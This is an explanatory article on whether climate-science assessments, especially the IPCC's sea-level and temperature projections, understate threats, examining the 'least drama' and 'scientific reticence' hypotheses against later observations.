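# "Erring on the side of least drama": do scientific risk assessments understate threats, in climate science and in AI?

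## What does "erring on the side of least drama" mean?

"Erring on the side of least drama" is a bias that some researchers think affects how scientists report threats. The phrase comes from the study of climate science. In *Climate change prediction*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argued that scientists demand more evidence for a surprising or alarming conclusion than for a mild one that fits what they already believe. The least-drama hypothesis is that scientists apply this double standard and, as a result, understate threats more often than they overstate them.

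Brysse and colleagues use "caution" in an unusual sense. A cautious bridge engineer assumes a heavier load than she expects, whereas a cautious scientist, as they use the word, predicts less harm than the evidence might support. They trace this habit to professional values such as restraint and dispassion. They say it holds other things being equal and has individual exceptions, and they do not mean it as a criticism of scientists.

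Brysse and colleagues also suspected that the effect is stronger in groups than in individuals. Their evidence was a single case, the 2007 climate report. Its sea-level figures left out the possibility that the polar ice sheets would flow faster in future, and several individual scientists soon published much higher estimates. One case is not enough to support a general claim about groups, and they called for more research.

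### The accusation of alarmism

Brysse and colleagues wrote their 2013 paper in reply to the opposite charge. For two decades, critics who doubted the reality or importance of human-made climate change had accused climate scientists of alarmism, or exaggerating the evidence. They usually blamed self-interest, since frightening results attract press coverage and research money, and the harshest critics spoke of a "hoax". Critics liked to quote the climatologist Stephen Schneider, who had written that scientists "have to offer up scary scenarios" and make little mention of their doubts. The full passage describes a conflict between being effective and being honest, and ends with Schneider's hope that a scientist can be both. He did concede that short news items pull scientists towards exaggeration. Brysse and colleagues defend the peer-reviewed work and the joint reports, and their hypothesis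 allows for a scientist who overstates things on television.

One side accuses scientists of raising false alarms, which are warnings of threats that do not materialise, and the other accuses them of missing threats that do. Statisticians call the corresponding mistakes Type 1 and Type 2 errors. In February 1992, NASA scientists who had measured high levels of an ozone-destroying chlorine compound over the Arctic warned that an ozone hole could open there that spring. The late winter was warmer than they expected, the cloud particles that the chemical reactions need did not form, and no hole appeared. People remembered the warning as a false alarm, even though the chemistry was sound and the scientists had said only that a hole could open, which a single mild spring does not refute. In the winter of 2010–11, the Arctic did get a hole comparable to those of some Antarctic years.

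One assessment can contain errors of both kinds. *Errors in Climate Science May Hide Real Risks* (2014), a summary by the Colorado research institute CIRES of a study by William Anderegg and colleagues, compares two items from the 2007 climate reports: an overstated melt rate for Himalayan glaciers and a range for sea-level rise that was low relative to other estimates.

Whether a projection missed a threat also depends on whether one compares events with its central estimate, which is the middle value, or its upper estimate, which is the high end of its range. The meaning of the upper estimate depends on the percentile that the forecasters chose. The 95th percentile leaves a one-in-twenty chance of something higher, and the 83rd leaves roughly a one-in-six chance. Brysse and colleagues cite a comparison in which the world warmed by 0.33 °C over the 16 years after 1990, in the upper part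 of the range from the 2001 climate report. The projection therefore understated the warming if judged by its central estimate, but its range covered what happened.

### How the IPCC makes a report

Most of the dispute concerns assessments, reports for decision-makers in which a panel of experts judges what existing research shows. The best-known come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body with 195 member states. It does no original research, according to the Reuters report *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026). Hundreds of experts write its reviews, which appear every five to seven years.

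Governments are involved in IPCC reports from the start. According to the IPCC's *Preparing Reports*, experts first draft an outline, and the member states decide whether to go ahead and on what scope. Governments, observer organisations and the IPCC's Bureau (its chairs and vice-chairs) then propose authors, and the Bureau selects them, considering the mix of disciplines, regions, gender and experience. After outside experts review the first draft, the authors revise it and add a first version of the Summary for Policymakers, the short front section that most readers see. Experts and governments comment on both. After another revision, governments send written comments on the summary alone.

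The IPCC (2024) counted 206,478 review comments on the Sixth Assessment, its most recent complete assessment, including 78,007 on the volume about physical science. The authors must give a written answer to every comment on the first two drafts, and the IPCC publishes the comments and answers along with the report.

The plenary session comes last. Government delegates go through the summary line by line, in consultation with the scientists who drafted it, until the participating countries agree on the wording. They "accept" the underlying chapters without debating the text. The IPCC (2024) presents the scientists' attendance as a safeguard that keeps changes to the summary consistent with the chapters. Under the procedures of the IPCC (2024), the lead authors are responsible for the final text, and an annex should describe any significant scientific disagreement that remains.

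An assessment can therefore become milder at more than one stage. Chapter authors may leave out the high end of the published results, and delegates may soften a sentence that the authors wanted to keep. The least-drama hypothesis is about the scientists. Pressure from governments is a separate cause, although it may have the same effect. Governments can also influence the panel through decisions about more than wording. In December 2026, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026), they settled the panel's budget for the coming year and again put off deciding when the seventh assessment's reports should appear.

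### Hansen on scientific reticence

Six years before the least-drama paper, Hansen (2007), a climate scientist at NASA, described a similar tendency among scientists in *Scientific reticence and sea level rise*. He recalled giving evidence in a lawsuit that car manufacturers had brought against California's air-quality regulator. He had said that sea level would probably rise by more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing. The manufacturers' lawyer asked him to name a glaciologist who publicly agreed, and he could not name one on the spot. Yet he had sensed deep concern among the relevant scientists in conversations and emails. He used the term "scientific reticence" for scientists' reluctance to publicly state a threat that they think likely.

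Hansen's evidence was mostly personal. In 1978 the glaciologist John Mercer warned that global warming could destroy the West Antarctic ice sheet, and Hansen noticed that the scientists who called Mercer alarmist seemed more authoritative. Hansen lost promised funding from the US Department of Energy after publishing a 1981 paper on the effects of fossil fuels. He thought journals more readily accept papers that do not claim too much and include plenty of caveats.

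Hansen's best evidence was a 1989 report by the journalist Richard Kerr on a conference where many scientists seemed to reject Hansen's statement to Congress that human-made warming had begun. One participant told Kerr that in a secret ballot most of those present would say the warming was probably there. Another was bothered that a scientist was telling Congress "things that we are reluctant to say ourselves". These remarks show a difference between what scientists believed privately and what they said publicly, which is what reticence means, but they are two remarks from one meeting. Hansen conceded that the matter was subjective and that he could not see how to prove it.

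"Reticence is fine for the IPCC", he wrote, because extreme care makes its conclusions authoritative. He also wanted the US National Academy of Sciences to produce a plain-language study of the ice sheets.

Hansen suggested, among other explanations, that scientists hold back to stay in a comfort zone where they need not worry about saying something that proves slightly wrong. Brysse and colleagues replied that this could not fully explain the tendency, because a forecaster who predicts too little is as wrong as one who predicts too much, so fear of being wrong alone gives no reason to lean either way. They made the same objection to the economist Ross Garnaut's suggestion that scientists dislike straying far from the average view of their colleagues, since that would pull estimates towards the middle from both sides.

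Hansen also suggested why scientists might err in one direction. They worry about "crying wolf" more immediately than about "fiddling while Rome burns". Brysse and colleagues took up this idea and credited it to his 2009 book, but it had already appeared in his published 2007 paper, though not in the preprint from March of that year. If a false alarm brings ridicule within months and a missed threat brings blame decades later or never, a scientist who fears being wrong will lean towards the milder statement.

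Ten years later, in *Scientific Reticence*, a draft for discussion, Hansen (2017) had become less sure how much reticence explained. He doubted that it was the only reason few colleagues had cited his long paper on ice melt, because recognised experts were unlikely to be ignoring the available information. He also acknowledged that his 1988 climate model had run too warm. It reached 1 °C of warming about five years before the real world did, largely because it assumed that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually cause 4.2 °C of warming, when the better figure is close to 3 °C. When colleagues decline to endorse an alarming number, their silence alone does not show whether they are reticent or think the number is too high.

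### Three claims that people run together

The statement "scientists understate threats" can mean at least three things, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

It can be a claim about outcomes, that the reports fell below what later happened. Testing this means comparing old projections with later measurements, which requires waiting years and deciding which estimate to use. The answer may also differ between quantities. In Science Feedback's review of a newspaper article on the subject, *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence*, one scientist accepted that polar ice was melting faster than scientists had first expected, but objected that many other changes were unfolding essentially as predicted.

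The phrase can also mean that the reports understated what the research showed, or what their own authors believed, at the time. This can be tested without waiting to see how the climate changes, by comparing a report with the papers it summarises or with what its authors say elsewhere. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, made this kind of claim when he told Brysse's team that scientists' best guesses were in many cases worse than those in the IPCC's reports. That is one scientist's impression of other people's guesses.

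Finally, "erring on the side of least drama" can be a claim that professional norms and fear for reputation caused the shortfall. This claim is central to the least-drama hypothesis and the hardest part to establish, because it requires evidence about the people who wrote the report and how they reached their wording.

Even the hypothesis's proponents do not always distinguish these claims. In Scientific American's *Scientists Have Been Underestimating the Pace of Climate Change* (2019), Oreskes, Oppenheimer and the philosopher Dale Jamieson found no reason to doubt that assessments accurately reflect the views of the expert community. They also found that scientists tend to underestimate how severe threats are and how fast they unfold. Together, these findings imply that assessments understate the threats but not expert opinion. But the three also describe panels that report only what every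 member can agree on, and so leave out the high values that some members believe in. This is consistent with their first finding only if "reflect" refers to the centre of expert opinion, so that assessments preserve the central estimate but lower the upper one. They add that not every underestimate need come from the pressures they describe.

A report can also understate the risk its sources describe without anyone noticing. If a panel leaves out a threat its members fear, and the threat happens not to materialise, comparing the report with events will show no error.

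Conversely, a report can prove too mild even though nobody held anything back. In 2007, Arctic summer sea ice shrank far below the previous record low. It retreated much faster than in any of the climate models that the IPCC had assessed for its report that year, and ended up well below the panel's worst case. The claim about outcomes is true here. But an IPCC author who cared nothing for reputation and reported the most alarming model result available would still have understated the loss, because no model projected so much. Ignorance is enough to explain the miss. Reticence might also have played a part earlier, if modellers discarded runs because they looked too dramatic, but showing that would take evidence other than the size of the error.

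## Why did the 2007 climate report leave out fast ice loss?

The IPCC knew about faster glacier flow when it wrote the 2007 report, unlike the Arctic sea-ice loss. Some glaciers in Greenland and Antarctica had already sped up, but the models did not reproduce this, and the panel still had to decide what to publish. Its decision is the main evidence for the least-drama hypothesis.

### What the glaciers were doing

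An ice sheet can lose ice when its surface melts or when its glaciers carry ice into the sea. Dynamic ice loss is the loss caused by glaciers flowing faster. West Antarctica is vulnerable to it because its ice sheet rests on ground below sea level, and floating ice shelves around the edge help hold the glaciers back. If the shelves weaken, the glaciers may speed up.

The ice sheet holds enough ice to raise sea level by 6 m, according to the 2001 report of the IPCC's Working Group I, which assesses physical science. Brysse and colleagues write that a rapid disintegration would raise sea level by 3 to 6 m over a few centuries to a few millennia. Even a "collapse" would therefore be slow by human standards. The 2007 report looked ahead to 2100, so what mattered was how much of the rise could come this century.

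In 2001 the panel described wide agreement that a major loss of West Antarctic ice this century was very unlikely, and its sea-level range made no allowance for one. The 2007 report also left out fast ice loss, but by then the panel could no longer justify the omission by calling such a loss very unlikely.

The glaciologist Eric Steig (2013), in *Ice hockey*, lists the observations that changed scientists' view of the ice sheets: ice shelves had collapsed on the Antarctic Peninsula, shelves in West Antarctica were thinning rapidly, and large glaciers behind them were accelerating. The ice sheets were still adding little to sea level. The report's *Draft Summary for Policymakers* (Alley, Berntsen and colleagues, 2006), finished in October 2006, estimated that Greenland and Antarctica together had added about 0.4 mm a year between 1993 and 2003, when the total rise was about 3.1 mm a year.

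Scientists had built the ice-sheet models to simulate whole continents, and had long doubted their results over periods shorter than tens of thousands of years. Parts of West Antarctica were now changing much faster than in the simulations. Brysse and colleagues report that some experts thought the acceleration was a temporary fluctuation that would matter little in the long run. Many others began to reconsider the ice sheet's future.

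### How the authors built the range

The published range of 0.18 to 0.59 m runs from the low end of the lowest emissions scenario to the high end of the highest, and compares the 2090s with the years 1980 to 1999. In the chapter behind it, IPCC (2007), the authors added up separate contributions. These are their figures for the highest scenario:

| Contribution to sea level, highest emissions scenario | Low (m) | High (m) |
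|---|---|---|
| Expansion of warming seawater | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Mountain glaciers and ice caps | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Greenland, surface melting and snowfall | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Antarctica, surface melting and snowfall | −0.14 | −0.03 |
| Recent speed-up of ice flow, continuing at the same rate | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| **Published range** | **0.26** | **0.59** |
| Left out: ice flow that speeds up as the world warms | −0.01 | 0.17 |

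(The columns do not add up exactly, because the separate uncertainties are largely independent and are unlikely all to fall at the same end.)

The Antarctic surface figures are negative because a warmer atmosphere should bring more snow to a continent that stays too cold for widespread melting. The report included that gain because models can calculate it. Without a model linking warming to faster glacier flow, the report left out any further acceleration. Even if all of the constant-flow term came from Antarctica, the middle of these figures would imply that the continent slightly lowers sea level this century.

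The constant-flow term was itself an assumption. The report described three possibilities for the recent acceleration. It might persist unchanged, as the headline figures assumed. It might instead fade over the coming decades, which would take 0.02 m off the projections, or grow in proportion to global temperature, which would add 0.1 to 0.2 m to the top of the range, depending on the scenario. The report included these two as alternatives and stressed that its authors could not assess the likelihood of any of the three.

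### What a coastal planner would have learned

According to Brysse and colleagues, the report's authors could have presented the ice sheets in at least four ways. A planner deciding how high to build a sea wall would have learned something different from each.

The 2007 report could have used the existing ice-sheet models and explained their flaws. A planner would then have received a total that looked complete, with a warning that one component came from models already known to underestimate the speed of ice loss. The report did this to a small extent, since its land-ice figures include whatever changes in flow a continental ice-sheet model can simulate.

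They could have collected several rough estimates and said how much they trusted each. This would have given the planner a wide range, perhaps reaching a metre or more, and shown how uncertain its upper end was. They decided against this, partly because the relevant studies were only just appearing and had not passed peer review.

The authors also considered printing the same figures and calling them a probable lower bound. Planners would then have known to allow for more sea level rise, though not how much more. The chapter's calculations give this option some support. If the acceleration faded, the projections would fall by only 2 cm, but the authors could not set a limit on how much a stronger acceleration would add.

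The 2007 report counted the contributions to sea-level rise that scientists could calculate reasonably well and held ice flow roughly constant. A planner who looked only at the table might have taken the top of its range, 0.59 m, as the worst case.

In the summary that governments approved in Paris, the IPCC did include a warning in the sea-level table, heading the column "Model-based range excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". On the next page, it estimated that ice flow increasing with temperature would add 0.1 to 0.2 m, raising the top of the highest scenario to a little under 0.8 m. It offered this figure only as an illustration, adding that it could not exclude larger values and knew too little to give a best estimate or an upper bound.

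These warnings had grown stronger during the final months. The October draft by Alley and colleagues has no such label on its projections. It also describes the projections as smaller than those of 2001 and puts the possible extra ice loss at 10 to 25% of each scenario's central estimate, or 3 to 11 cm. The approved text replaced these statements with the larger figure and the statement about upper bounds. The two versions don't show whether the scientists or the government delegates made the changes, but they do count against the idea that the approval process diluted this warning.

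The chapter also kept an admission that between 1961 and 2003 the sea had risen faster than the known contributions could explain, by about 0.7 mm a year, with an uncertainty just as large. It added that this gap "may imply an underestimate in projections".

### The dispute over the numbers

Criticism began before the report was published. According to Angus (2007), Robert Correll, who had chaired an assessment of the Arctic climate, thought a figure below one metre would misrepresent what was known.

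Some newspapers then wrongly read the table as good news. They reported that the panel had cut its projection from 88 cm to 59 cm, as RealClimate (2007), a blog written by climate scientists, pointed out. The 2001 figure of 88 cm came from a different treatment of uncertainty, and the IPCC noted in the approved summary that the earlier ranges would have been similar under the new method.

That September, Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues criticised the panel's approach in *The Limits of Consensus*, published in *Science* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2007). Oppenheimer, a Princeton geoscientist, led the group and had been a lead author of IPCC reports. The researchers argued that governments no longer needed the IPCC to establish agreement that climate change was real, and now needed to know about the extreme possibilities. By concentrating on what everyone could accept, they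 said, the panel drew attention to expected outcomes, which became fixed in policymakers' minds once they appeared as numbers.

Susan Solomon, who had co-chaired Working Group I, replied with colleagues in January 2008. They opened their letter by calling several of the article's statements misleading and objecting to the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led the group to understate the risk (reproduced in India Environment Portal, *A closer look at the IPCC report*, 2008). They also pointed to the warnings in the summary. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues answered in *Response* (2008) that a warning in the text does not make up for a number in a prominent table, because people quote the number and drop the warning. They said public discussion often cited 59 cm as the maximum with no qualification.

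Solomon's group was right that the summary disclosed the omission, and the newspaper reports bear out Oppenheimer's prediction about how people would read it. The misreading of the table is evidence about how well the report communicated, but it does not show that the authors held back something they believed.

### What the authors told the interviewers

Brysse and colleagues asked the authors why they had made this choice. They held open-ended interviews between 2008 and 2011, in person, by telephone and by email. The anthropologist Jessica O'Reilly spoke to scientists who studied or assessed the West Antarctic ice sheet, and Brysse spoke to ozone researchers.

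Solomon, the glaciologist Richard Alley and the climate scientist Jonathan Gregory, who had all helped draft the summary, defended the decision as the best judgement possible with the information available at the time. The paper lists four critics: Oppenheimer, Jonathan Overpeck, who had also helped draft the summary, and two other scientists. They objected that the panel had set a poor precedent, given too little weight to research that did not rely on full models, and made the likely rise look smaller than it was.

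O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012) give the fullest account of the decision in *The rapid disintegration of projections*. The title refers to how agreement about West Antarctica broke down between the 2001 and 2007 reports. The IPCC's authors had become less certain because of both new information and what the researchers call "cultural processes", including how the IPCC selected its authors and how they worked together.

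The climatologist Judith Curry, a frequent critic of the IPCC, published long extracts from the study in her blog post *On the rapid disintegration of projections* (Curry, 2012). In those extracts, the 2007 report's authors agree that new data were the main cause of the omission. New writing teams, a new chapter structure and the panel's higher public profile made the uncertainty harder to handle. The 2001 report had given a highly uncertain upper bound for how fast the ice sheet could disintegrate in the long term. The 2007 authors withdrew that bound and wrote that there was "no consensus" on the size of the effect.

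Nobody whom O'Reilly interviewed about the case mentioned pressure to reach a consensus. This weakens the charge that scientists pushed for agreement too early, although people who share a professional habit may not experience it as pressure. Writing teams within the same assessment also behaved differently. Those dealing with climate sensitivity, the warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide, showed the full spread of plausible values. Working Group II, which assesses the effects of climate change, gave a range for the ice sheets' combined long-term contribution to sea level rise and stated its confidence in it. So the IPCC's rules did not require Working Group I to leave out a range, at least for the long term.

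Curry found no misconduct. She blamed overconfidence in 2001 and the failure in 2007 to explain openly what had changed. She would have included every plausible estimate, even back-of-the-envelope ones. O'Reilly and her co-authors were less sure what the panel should have done. They thought it might have been right not to force agreement where there was none, and that it could also have published the range of numbers and drawn attention to the disagreement.

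Oreskes and Oppenheimer co-wrote both this study and the least-drama paper, and Oppenheimer had already criticised the decision in print. Both papers also draw on the same programme of interviews, so they do not confirm each other independently. The earlier paper examines the decision in more detail and attributes it mainly to organisation and new data.

### The estimates that followed

Higher estimates soon appeared. RealClimate (2010) listed four broad assessments and six papers, all concluding that sea level could rise by more than a metre by 2100. The one notable exception was a lower estimate that its authors withdrew after the blog's contributors found numerical errors.

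Researchers made the new estimates by working around the missing ice-sheet models in different ways. Some measured how sea level had changed with global temperature in the past and applied that relationship to projected warming. Skeptical Science's *How much will sea levels rise in the 21st Century?* reports that one such study projected a rise of 75 to 190 cm by 2100. This method includes fast ice loss without modelling it, but depends on the past relationship continuing.

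The glaciologists Tad Pfeffer, Joel Harper and Shad O'Neel instead looked for physical limits on how much ice could reach the sea by 2100. Their highest figure was about 2 m of sea level rise, well above most informed earlier estimates of the upper limit. Much of the press nevertheless took their 2008 paper as a downward revision, according to the editors' introduction to *A response to RealClimate's post on our paper about sea level rise* (Pfeffer, Harper and O'Neel, 2008). Because the 2 m figure is a physical limit, comparing it with the top of a model range makes the IPCC's shortfall look larger than a comparison of central estimates would.

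The IPCC raised its projections in 2013, when its *Sea Level Change* chapter included an allowance for faster ice flow and gave a range of 0.26 to 0.82 m for the end of the century. This range is only roughly comparable with the 2007 one because the baseline periods and emissions scenarios differ. Still, its top value is close to the nearly 0.8 m that a reader could have worked out from the 2007 caveat. Much of the revision consisted of including in the table a possibility that the 2007 report had already described in its text.

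The new upper estimate was not a worst case either. Church, Clark and colleagues, who wrote the 2013 chapter, complained in a letter to *Science* that reporters had treated it as one. They explained that further ice loss could add as much as several tenths of a metre, and that they lacked the evidence to give probabilities for levels above their range.

### How much the least-drama hypothesis explains

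No model could produce a best estimate for fast ice loss, and specialists disagreed about whether the acceleration would last. These problems are enough to explain why the report gave no best estimate, since even an author with no fear of drama would have faced them.

Publication deadlines explain why the report did not cite the estimates of a metre or more. They explain less about the authors' thinking, because the authors had seen some of the new methods and findings before the papers came out. A rule that admits only published work is neutral in principle, but in this case it lowered the result because the newest research pointed to higher figures.

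The choice of what to put in the summary's table is harder to explain in these ways. The authors had calculated the effect of faster flow for every scenario and included the figures in the chapter's own table, so they could have added them to the summary's table as an extra column. They could not say how likely either that acceleration or constant flow was. The two assumptions had equally weak support, and the authors used the less alarming one, constant flow, for the headline range, as the least-drama hypothesis predicts.

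A bias against dramatic findings is not the only explanation that fits. The authors also passed over the mildest of the three possibilities, in which the acceleration fades. A team that simply preferred low numbers would have been tempted to choose it, though this is weak evidence because the difference was only 2 cm. The authors may instead have assumed that present conditions would continue, a common default when nobody knows better, which would have produced the same table. Brysse and colleagues count such attachment to the status quo as part of the tendency they describe. But it would lead scientists to understate good surprises as well as bad ones, whereas their hypothesis is about a bias in one direction. A single case in which the surprise was bad cannot show which explanation is correct.

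The case also does not show that groups are more cautious than individuals. The individuals who published higher estimates worked later, used other methods and did not have to follow the IPCC's rules on sources. A fair comparison would require each 2007 author's own estimate of sea-level rise, given separately at the time, but nobody appears to have recorded those estimates.

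## Have climate assessments understated what later happened?

The IPCC has published projections since 1990, so scientists can now check some of them against measurements. Its sea-level projections from the 2000s were too low, and Arctic sea ice shrank faster than any of its models projected, but its temperature projections have held up well.

### Sea level

Rahmstorf and colleagues (2007) compared the IPCC's 2001 projections with what had happened since. According to Brysse and colleagues' summary, the IPCC had projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 mm a year, but it rose by 3.3 mm a year between 1993 and 2006. The *Copenhagen Diagnosis*, a 2009 review by an international group of scientists, reported a rise of 3.4 mm a year over 15 years, about 80% above past projections.

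Brysse and colleagues treat the 2009 review as independent support, although they note that its data overlap substantially with Rahmstorf's. If 3.4 mm is 80% above the projection, the projection was about 1.9 mm. The two comparisons therefore measure the same gap over nearly the same years and are little more than one test.

Rahmstorf and his co-authors found that sea level was following the upper limit of the projected range, so the IPCC's central estimate was too low but its upper estimate roughly held. They warned that the projections and observations overlapped for only a short period, that natural swings from decade to decade could explain much of the discrepancy, and that it was too early to expect sea level to keep following the upper limit. They also attributed most of the rapid rise to warming seawater and melting glaciers outside the polar regions. The ice sheets had contributed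 little, though their share was growing quickly. Brysse and colleagues trace the underestimate partly to ice loss from Greenland and Antarctica, but on Rahmstorf's account that loss could explain only a small part of it by 2006.

The gap persisted over the next few years. According to Skeptical Science's *Rahmstorf et al. Validate IPCC Temperature Projections, Find Sea Level Rise Underestimated*, a 2012 follow-up study found that the central sea-level projections in the 2001 and 2007 reports were about 60% too low.

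In 2008 Roger Pielke Jr., who studies science policy, extended the comparison back to the first IPCC report, from 1990. Brysse and colleagues report his finding that the sea had risen faster than two of the three earlier reports projected, but more slowly than the middle projection of the 1990 report. The 1990 report had also projected too much warming. Brysse and colleagues conclude from these studies that the "most recent three assessments" show either no bias or underestimation. That describes those three fairly, but it leaves out the 1990 report, the only one of the four that overestimated.

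The two errors of 1990 probably had the same cause, since a forecaster who expects too much warming will usually expect too much sea-level rise as well. In *IPCC Second Scientific Assessment*, the sea-level chapter of the 1996 report, Warrick, Le Provost and colleagues explain that their estimates were lower than those of 1990 mainly because the IPCC had come to expect less warming.

### How errors cancelled in the 1996 report

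The 1996 projection looks like a success. In 2025 Torbjörn Törnqvist, a geologist at Tulane University, and his colleagues compared it with three decades of satellite measurements. According to Tulane's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*, the IPCC's most likely figure for the 30 years was almost 8 cm, and the sea rose by 9 cm. That is roughly 2.6 mm a year projected and 3 mm observed, so the 1996 report came closer than the 2001 report that replaced it.

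But the IPCC had also underestimated the contribution of the ice sheets by more than 2 cm. If its total was only about 1 cm too low, it must have overestimated the other contributions, taken together, by roughly 1 cm or more. According to *Sea levels are rising as predicted* (2025), a news account of the study, the IPCC had slightly overestimated the expansion of warming seawater and had got the smaller glaciers about right. It had treated Greenland and Antarctica as negligible, but they supplied nearly a quarter of the rise. It had also underestimated how much groundwater people would pump out, most of which ends up in the sea. Since that error was also on the low side, the overestimate elsewhere must have been larger than the ice alone would suggest.

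The size of each error depends on whose measurements one uses. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improved closure of the global mean sea level budget from observational advances*, give higher figures than *The budget is closed* (2022), a summary of an earlier study:

| Contribution to sea level | *The budget is closed*, 1993–2016 (mm a year) | Zheng and colleagues, 1993–2023 (mm a year) | The 1993–2023 rate over 30 years (cm) |
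|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion of warming seawater | 1.1 | 1.46 | 4.4 |
| Glaciers | 0.6 | 0.66 | 2.0 |
| Greenland | 0.6 | 0.59 | 1.8 |
| Antarctica | 0.2 | 0.44 | 1.3 |
| Water stored on land | 0.3 | 0.32 | 1.0 |
| **Measured total** | **3.0** | **3.41** | **10.2** |

On the newer figures, the 1996 projection was more than 2 cm too low in total. The ice sheets added about 3 cm, nearly all of which the IPCC had missed, so an overestimate of almost 1 cm elsewhere must still have partly offset that error. It is less certain that the overestimate was in seawater expansion, because the two studies differ on expansion by 0.36 mm a year, or about 1 cm over 30 years, which is as large as the overestimate itself. The studies cover different periods, but Zheng and colleagues found that expansion sped up only slightly between 1993 and 2023, so most of the difference probably comes from how the two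 teams measured expansion.

A close match between projected and observed total sea level rise does not show that the IPCC's projections can be trusted for the next 30 years, because the errors behind the match need not keep cancelling. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the ice loss missing from the projection doubles every 30 years, from 2 cm to 4 cm to 8 cm, while the overestimate of everything else stays at 1 cm. The projection is then short by 1 cm in the first 30 years, 3 cm in the next 30 and 7 cm in the last 30, or 11 cm altogether. A planner who checked only the total after the first 30 years would have seen almost no sign of the later shortfalls.

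The ice sheets could also raise the sea far more than the glaciers could. *Sea level projected to rise 1-2 ft, but major cause still uncertain*, an article in the oil-industry magazine *Offshore*, lists UN forecasts for the coming century that match those in the 1996 report. In these forecasts, seawater expansion contributes 28 cm of a total rise of 49 cm, glaciers 16 cm and Greenland 6 cm. If they melted completely, the glaciers would raise the sea by only half a metre and Greenland by 7.6 m. The IPCC had understated the contribution that could eventually become the largest.

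Ignorance is enough to explain the 1996 chapter's error, as it is with the Arctic sea ice of 2007. Warrick and colleagues do not seem to have been hiding a fear. They called the polar ice sheets a major source of uncertainty. They mentioned the concern that West Antarctica might "surge", explained that they knew too little to quantify the risk, and judged a major rise from its collapse by 2100 to be unlikely. Six years earlier, the IPCC could not tell from the data whether Antarctica as a whole was adding to sea level or reducing it. According to Tulane University's account, scientists in the mid-1990s also knew little about how warming ocean water could destabilise the Antarctic ice from below.

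### The 2013 report and the satellites

The IPCC's 2013 projections, which allow for faster ice flow, start in 2007 and have done much better.

Wang, Church and colleagues (2021), in *Reconciling global mean and regional sea level change in projections and observations*, compared the projections with observations from 2007 to 2018. After removing the effects of natural cycles such as El Niño, they found that the sea had risen at almost exactly the projected rate, by 3.8 to 4.0 mm a year depending on how they corrected the satellite data. Church had also helped write the 2013 chapter, but the finding does not depend on his group alone.

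In *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations*, Camargo, Malagón-Santos and colleagues extended the check to 2022 and broke it down by ocean region. The IPCC had projected that sea level would rise 4.0 mm a year worldwide under a medium emissions scenario, and satellites measured 3.7 mm. The projections were too high across most of the equatorial Atlantic and too low in the eastern equatorial Pacific. For water added by melting ice and other sources on land, they were too high almost everywhere, at 2.3 mm a year against a measured 1.8 mm.

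The IPCC appears here to have overstated the very part of the rise that critics had accused it of understating, but the measured parts do not add up to the measured total. Camargo and colleagues put the other part, from changes in the ocean's density and circulation, at 0.7 mm a year, when the IPCC had projected 1.6 mm. Their two parts come to 2.5 mm, more than 1 mm short of the measured total, so at least some of the apparent overestimate must come from errors in the measurements. Zheng and colleagues, who cover the slightly longer period from 2005 to 2023, put expansion at 1.55 mm and added water at 2.24 mm, both within 0.1 mm of the IPCC's projections. Their figure for added water falls to about 2.0 mm when they use satellites that measure the ocean's mass through its gravity. The IPCC may therefore have overstated the water added from land by anything from almost nothing to half a millimetre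 a year, but its projection of the total rise was close in either case.

This success is less impressive than it sounds, partly because the projections were published in 2013, when the first six years of the test period could already be seen. A match in the average rate is also weak evidence that sea-level rise is accelerating as projected. Wang and colleagues found that the measured acceleration was above the projection for low emissions, and between or above those for middle and high emissions, but the uncertainties were so wide that it was compatible with all three. They left open how fast the ice sheets will add water late in the century.

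### Temperature

Temperature has the most complete record. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) searched the literature for early climate models that had projected both future temperature and the greenhouse gases driving it. They found 14 projections in 11 papers and added those of the first three IPCC reports, for a total of 17. They left the 2007 IPCC report out of the main analysis because the ten years to 2017 were too few for useful conclusions.

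The first test compared the warming that each model projected with the warming that followed. A projection counted as consistent if the 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero. Ten of the 17 projections were consistent, four had projected too much warming, and three had projected too little.

A projection can fail this test even if the model is good. Its authors have to assume how much carbon dioxide and other pollution people will emit, and may guess wrong. So Hausfather and colleagues also divided each model's warming by the change in forcing that it assumed. Forcing is the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other influences trap, in watts per square metre. They multiplied the result by 3.7, the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide:

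implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

A model that warms by 1 °C for every 2 watts of extra forcing has an implied response of 1.85 °C. The researchers calculated the same quantity for the real world, using measured temperatures and the best estimates of actual forcing. On this test, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations, two were too sensitive, and one was not sensitive enough.

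Pielke has long objected to grading old forecasts generously. In a comment on *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (Schmidt 2019), a blog post by one of the study's authors, he wrote that the study confirmed something obvious, that Hansen's 1988 forecasts "ran hot". Two of Hansen's three scenarios did project too much warming, but they passed once Hausfather and colleagues allowed for the forcing the scenarios had assumed. Hansen mainly blames his model's high sensitivity. Both explanations may be partly right, since a model can be somewhat too sensitive and still pass a test that has wide margins.

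The 14 out of 17 is the better test of the least-drama hypothesis, which is about how scientists judge evidence on the climate. The ten out of 17 is more relevant to someone who wanted to know in 1988 how warm the world would be in 2017, because that also required a correct guess about emissions. Neither score shows a lean towards mild projections. Four of the seven misses under the ten out of 17 score were on the alarming side, as were two of the three under the other, but these numbers are far too small for the difference to mean anything.

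The projections in all three IPCC reports passed the simple comparison, and the seven that failed it came from individual papers. Pielke had judged the IPCC's 1990 projection too warm, and Hausfather and colleagues agree that it assumed the wrong forcing. But with data to 2017, the warming itself fell within the margins.

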